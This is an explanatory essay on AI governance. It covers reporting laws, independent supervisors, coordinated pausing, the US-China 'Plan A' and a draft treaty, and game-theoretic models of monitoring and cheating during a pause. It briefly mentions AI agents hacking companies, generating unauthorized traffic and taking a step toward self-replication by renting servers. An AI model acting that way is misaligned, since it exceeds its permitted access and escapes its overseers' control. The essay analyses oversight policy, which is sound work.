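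None of these three laws sets a capability level at which every developer must stop. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. This makes a promise to pause enforceable if the framework includes one, but it also gives companies a reason to leave it out. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the California law's second month, though it gave other reasons.

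A fine of that size means little to a company that has just raised $81 billion. Defenders of the laws can reply that the duty to report matters more than the fine, because it creates a record that investigators can check and protects employees who point out false statements. A legislature that later wants to limit speed could also build on the existing reporting system. Until then, the laws help the public judge the danger much more than they help rivals slow down together.

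### Telling a few people first

Confidential reports can include details that would help attackers or competitors if a company published them. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 would pass such reports to the people who can prepare defences. A government could ask for reports earlier, when a model shows a precursor ability, which is one that tends to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model that can rent a server and pass the identity checks can already do one step of self-replication.

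How much warning a reporting requirement gives depends on the threshold that triggers a report. If a dangerous ability arrived at a time horizon of 40 hours, and horizons doubled every four months, a report at 10 hours would give eight months' warning. Time horizons are only a rough guide to such abilities, so the real warning could be much shorter.

Secrecy makes coordination harder in an assurance game, where a laboratory needs to know that its rivals have seen the evidence too. A coordinator could send every leading laboratory the same short notice at the same time, with a list of recipients. This would create common knowledge among them without telling the public how the model works. But the notice would not reach employees and legislators, who are the people most likely to press for a slowdown if the laboratories ignore it. Publishing the fact that a model has crossed the line, while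 keeping the details confidential, would give them grounds to do so.

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up for AI incidents is a form of confidential sharing between governments. Each government would use it to report accidents after they happened. A precursor report would be more useful for agreeing on a slowdown, but it would also reveal to the other side how advanced a country's best laboratory was.

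### Evaluators with a desk, and supervisors with a stop

Embedded evaluators can see all four kinds of information and choose which to pass on. An evaluator could certify only that a company had kept its capability research below an agreed share of its computing power. Rivals would learn that the company had slowed, but not how its models work or how good they are. Such certificates would also shorten the monitoring lag, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can determine whether a firm is willing to stop first.

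Anthropic compares its plan for embedded evaluators to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think the plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately take action such as freezing a product. An evaluator who has only access and the right to publish is closer to an auditor, whose report may arrive after the training run has finished.

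One proposal is a supervisor paid from a fund to which all the participating laboratories contribute. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to a laboratory's chief executive. A contract could create the role before any law did, much as the New York clearing house examined and expelled banks before the United States had a central bank.

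Supervisors may not use the powers they have. The Swiss regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. A laboratory could also withdraw from the contract to avoid an expensive stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept both points. They want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and expect lasting oversight to need a law.

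They also suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, as many treaties do. In the first worked example, where slowing together was worth 4 and racing together 2, this removes the risk of going first, because a laboratory that signs gets 4 if its rival signs too and loses nothing if its rival doesn't. That is enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma both laboratories would sign and then cheat, so the supervisor would have to catch them.

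### Publishing who can say no

A laboratory could start with a smaller step, without anyone else's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to state publicly who inside it can stop a training run or a release, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An acceptable answer names a person, gives a date and a number that outsiders can measure, and either describes a stop that someone has used or tested or admits that nobody has done so. They argue that a laboratory can publish this without slowing down or revealing its capabilities.

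They would add two figures for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. The laboratory would also commit in advance to what the reviewers must finish before the next step. In the OpenAI case, engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A company that trains a new generation every few months can't have many two-month delays between noticing a problem and understanding it.

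A laboratory's build time gives information about governance, but it also shows rivals whether the laboratory is speeding up. A fall from eight months to four, for example, could make them hurry. The same figure would help to confirm a slowdown, so it may still be worth publishing. It would reveal changes slowly, because each generation yields only one number.

A laboratory could answer every question well and keep racing, since the first stage of the proposal includes no request to slow down. Its supporters expect investors and customers to favour laboratories that can show who is in charge. They offer little evidence that buyers will, and three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions. The advance commitment seems the most valuable part because it gives rivals a specific point at which to expect a pause, which a chart of capabilities does not.

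### Pausing together after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, makes the pause part of the scheme. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research papers.
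3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Each developer resumes only when its work meets set safety thresholds.

The third step strengthens the incentive to test honestly. Suppose a laboratory has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability and would lose 5 units by pausing alone. Its expected loss from honest testing is then 1 unit. If its rivals pause too and it loses only 1 unit by pausing, the expected loss falls to 0.2. The laboratory still has some reason to prefer an easy test, so someone else should set the pass mark.

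Google's model hacked three companies in May 2026, and the public heard about it in September. Under the scheme, Google might have told its competitors in May, and they could then have searched their own records two months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Whether they would also have paused depends on how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as similar, and *Coordinated Pausing* defines neither.

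The second definition also determines who gains from a pause. If the pause covers only models as capable as the one that failed, a laboratory that is behind can keep working until it catches up. The leading laboratories will dislike this, but a pause that also stopped those behind them would reward whichever laboratory had rushed most before the test.

The proposal has four versions, and they differ in what makes the other developers stop:

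| Version | Why the others pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Any developer can ignore it |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | Most exposed to antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | A developer can decline to sign |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them | Needs legislation, and stops at the border |

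A joint pause by AI developers may violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A good motive may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that having an auditor notify every developer could avoid some of these concerns, since the developers would not deal with one another directly. However, a court can still find an agreement among competitors who coordinate through a common partner.

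Legislation would deal with the antitrust problem more cleanly, because a developer that pauses to comply with the law has not conspired with anyone. A legislature could also exempt safety pauses from antitrust rules. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93 percent agreed in principle that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is deciding what should trigger the pause.

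### Two plans for Washington and Beijing

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it recommends this course, but it does not claim to predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

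In Gan's summary of Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime as the centre of the plan. The plan does not need a world regulator. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained that each country would regulate its own companies, and he estimated that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in data centres that countries could declare.

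*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping much earlier. Its draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse.

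The two plans take opposite approaches to disclosing how systems are built. Plan A relies on what Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as complete openness about research. The treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on computing power would fail without such restrictions. The treaty's cap on the largest permitted run is 100 times the threshold below which runs need no approval. Research has been reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three a year. If that continued, a run that needs no approval could match today's largest permitted run in a little over four years.

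Plan A accepts that algorithms spread and tries to steer progress towards larger training runs, which inspectors can see. This may not be enough for a five-year pause. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, uses a similar estimate, that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with 1 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed it up.

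Each side has a serious objection to the other. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a complete and permanent pause would collapse within years or decades and restart the race in worse conditions, with covert projects a growing danger in the meantime. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement may not last, but reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take and that governments that prepare for a long halt can always shorten it. They also argue against waiting, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

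Critics of Plan A say it specifies how information is shared better than how decisions are made. A post also called *AI 2040* complains that the deal is only half a deal because it has no actual decision procedures. The planners partly concede this in *Additional research for Plan A*, where they describe governance within the United States as a part they are especially uncertain about. An inspector's report that a training run looks dangerous achieves nothing if two governments have no agreed way to rule on it.

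Neither plan has the political support it needs. Scher and colleagues offer a staged version of their plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be such a first stage, but it doesn't commit either country to a second.

### Why time runs short during a pause

In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, cheating gets faster as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding computing power. In the example, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so a secret programme that began a year into the pause would do its own research twice as fast as one that began on the first day.

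The table shows how many months the other side has before a secret advance succeeds.

| Situation | Start of pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival six months behind, with less computing power | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Rival six months behind, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month advance would be decisive | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

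The first rival slows as it gets closer to the leader, because it has less left to learn from it, while the second keeps accelerating because it does all its own research at the leader's full speed.

How much monitoring this calls for follows from what each country stands to gain. In the example, complying is worth 2.5, an unanswered breach 3.2, and a breach that the other side answers in time 1. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, so a country complies when *p* is at least 32 percent. With discoveries arriving at a rate of *m* a month and a window of *w* months, that chance is

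*p* = 1 − exp(−*mw*).

The chance of discovery within the window reaches 32 percent when *mw*, the monthly discovery rate multiplied by the window in months, is 0.383. A 12-month window therefore needs a discovery rate of 0.032 a month, and a 4.4-month window needs 0.087. In the example, neither country gains enough from the agreement to pay for a rate above 0.056, so an agreement with the 12-month window can begin, but one with the 4.4-month window can't unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

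A slow response to a breach shortens the main agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts until month 10.9, compared with month 18.9 if the country can respond instantly.

Deterring a breach is also easier than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent in the first case would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would accept.

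Evidence of danger can weaken the threat that enforces the agreement, which is that each country will race if the other cheats. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and the rival will know this. When Gan uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race between the countries has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, no amount of monitoring can support an agreement at first. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4.

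These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause counts as a defeat. In the simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while its rival cheats still reaches the final milestone first. The agreement would be much more stable if only reaching that milestone first mattered. Gan replies that a country might use a temporary lead before then.

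*Plan A by AI 2040* proposes a 60-month pause and caps the growth of robot and computing production at a factor of four a year, or a doubling every six months. If computing power kept growing at that rate, it would increase about a thousandfold during the pause, and research speed would increase about 32-fold. The cap would therefore have to be much tighter during the pause, or monitoring would have to be much cheaper. Openness about research adds to the problem by making the two countries more alike, though it also makes an undeclared project easier to recognize.

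### Keeping investment from deciding the matter

Long computing contracts can make a joint slowdown unaffordable, so one remedy is to include terms for a slowdown in the contracts. In the earlier example, a laboratory that slows down must pay for computers it no longer needs. If that bill is 1.5, slowing together is worth 2.5 to each laboratory and racing alone is worth 3, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A clause that cancels two-thirds of the bill during a joint pause raises the value of slowing together to 3.5. This restores the assurance game, although each laboratory will slow down only if it is about 88 percent sure that its rival will too.

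If a contract excuses a customer from paying because of a safety pause, the trigger should be outside the customer's control, such as a regulator's order or a pause by a set number of laboratories. Otherwise the customer could claim a safety pause whenever its sales were poor. A supplier that estimated a 5 percent chance each year of losing the whole payment might charge roughly 5 percent more for the clause.

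Suppliers have a good reason to refuse. They borrow to build data centres, and in a joint pause all their customers would need fewer chips at once, so they couldn't count on finding another tenant. They would accept postponed payments more readily than cancelled ones. SpaceX already lets Anthropic leave their contract with 90 days' notice, so at least one large supplier will sell flexible capacity. Laboratories can also prepare without their suppliers' help. *Coordinated Pausing* repeats earlier advice that laboratories plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising release dates.

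The treaty's limit on training is the same for everyone, which removes one reason to rush before it takes effect. But the treaty lets people keep using existing models, so a laboratory that finished a huge training run the day before the limit took effect could keep using the resulting model. Governments could close this gap by announcing that the limit will also cover any model trained after a date that has already passed.

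Plan A's cap on growth has a similar weakness, because it rewards whoever starts with the largest base. If production quadruples each year, a country that raised its yearly chip production by 20 units just before the count could produce 320 more units a year two years later. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious terms for the countries to settle on. Basing each country's share on a past year, or on a fixed ratio between the two countries, would at least remove the reward for raising production just before the count.

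A rule that binds every company on the same day removes the fear of moving first. In Gan's earlier model, such a rule achieves far more than restraint by a single laboratory. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such rules within a country. Under them, a laboratory would have to convince a neutral body that its next step was safe, as aircraft makers do, but could keep its methods secret from competitors.

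A foreign rival weakens the case considerably. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the common rule that was best when only domestic laboratories were considered lets a foreign follower overtake them after about 13.6 months. The table gives the chance of catastrophe from either country, assuming that the follower keeps racing and that the danger ends with the first arrival.

| Rule in the leading country | Global probability of catastrophe |
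|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 87% |
| 2.5% of computing power on capability research | 57% |
| 5% on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% |

The ceiling makes the leader's own development safer, but it slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The last two rules spread the delay over the whole period. A domestic limit can therefore help even without an international agreement, as long as the delay doesn't all fall in the final months. Including foreign laboratories would help more, because the follower keeps racing under a domestic limit.

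### What restraint costs

Even a perfectly enforced pause delays whatever good safe AI would do. Carlsmith compares that loss with the danger the pause avoids. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The reduction needed is about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and about 1 percentage point for someone who cares about the people alive today.

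Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily pass this test, but later years might not. By the same reasoning, a rule that kept the pause in place until someone had proved AI safe could do more harm than good. Nick Bostrom, considering only the interests of people alive now, has argued for a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay.

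Real pauses have further drawbacks. To approve the next step in AI development, an international body would need to see how the systems work, and some of its staff might pass this information to a rival government. A country could avoid such leaks by sharing its methods openly, but it would give up its lead in algorithms. A body strong enough to restrain every country might also concentrate power dangerously, particularly if it controlled the only permitted AI project. A badly designed pause could let authoritarian states catch up with or overtake democracies.

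Supporters of the treaty reply that racing concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues point out that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps ten people or fewer would command it. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development carries this danger but thinks some forms of restraint could still make things worse. Carlsmith also thinks an agreement based on computing power could plausibly hold for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable years for safety research. Carlsmith therefore favors immediately building the means to slow down, then deciding how long to use them as evidence comes in.
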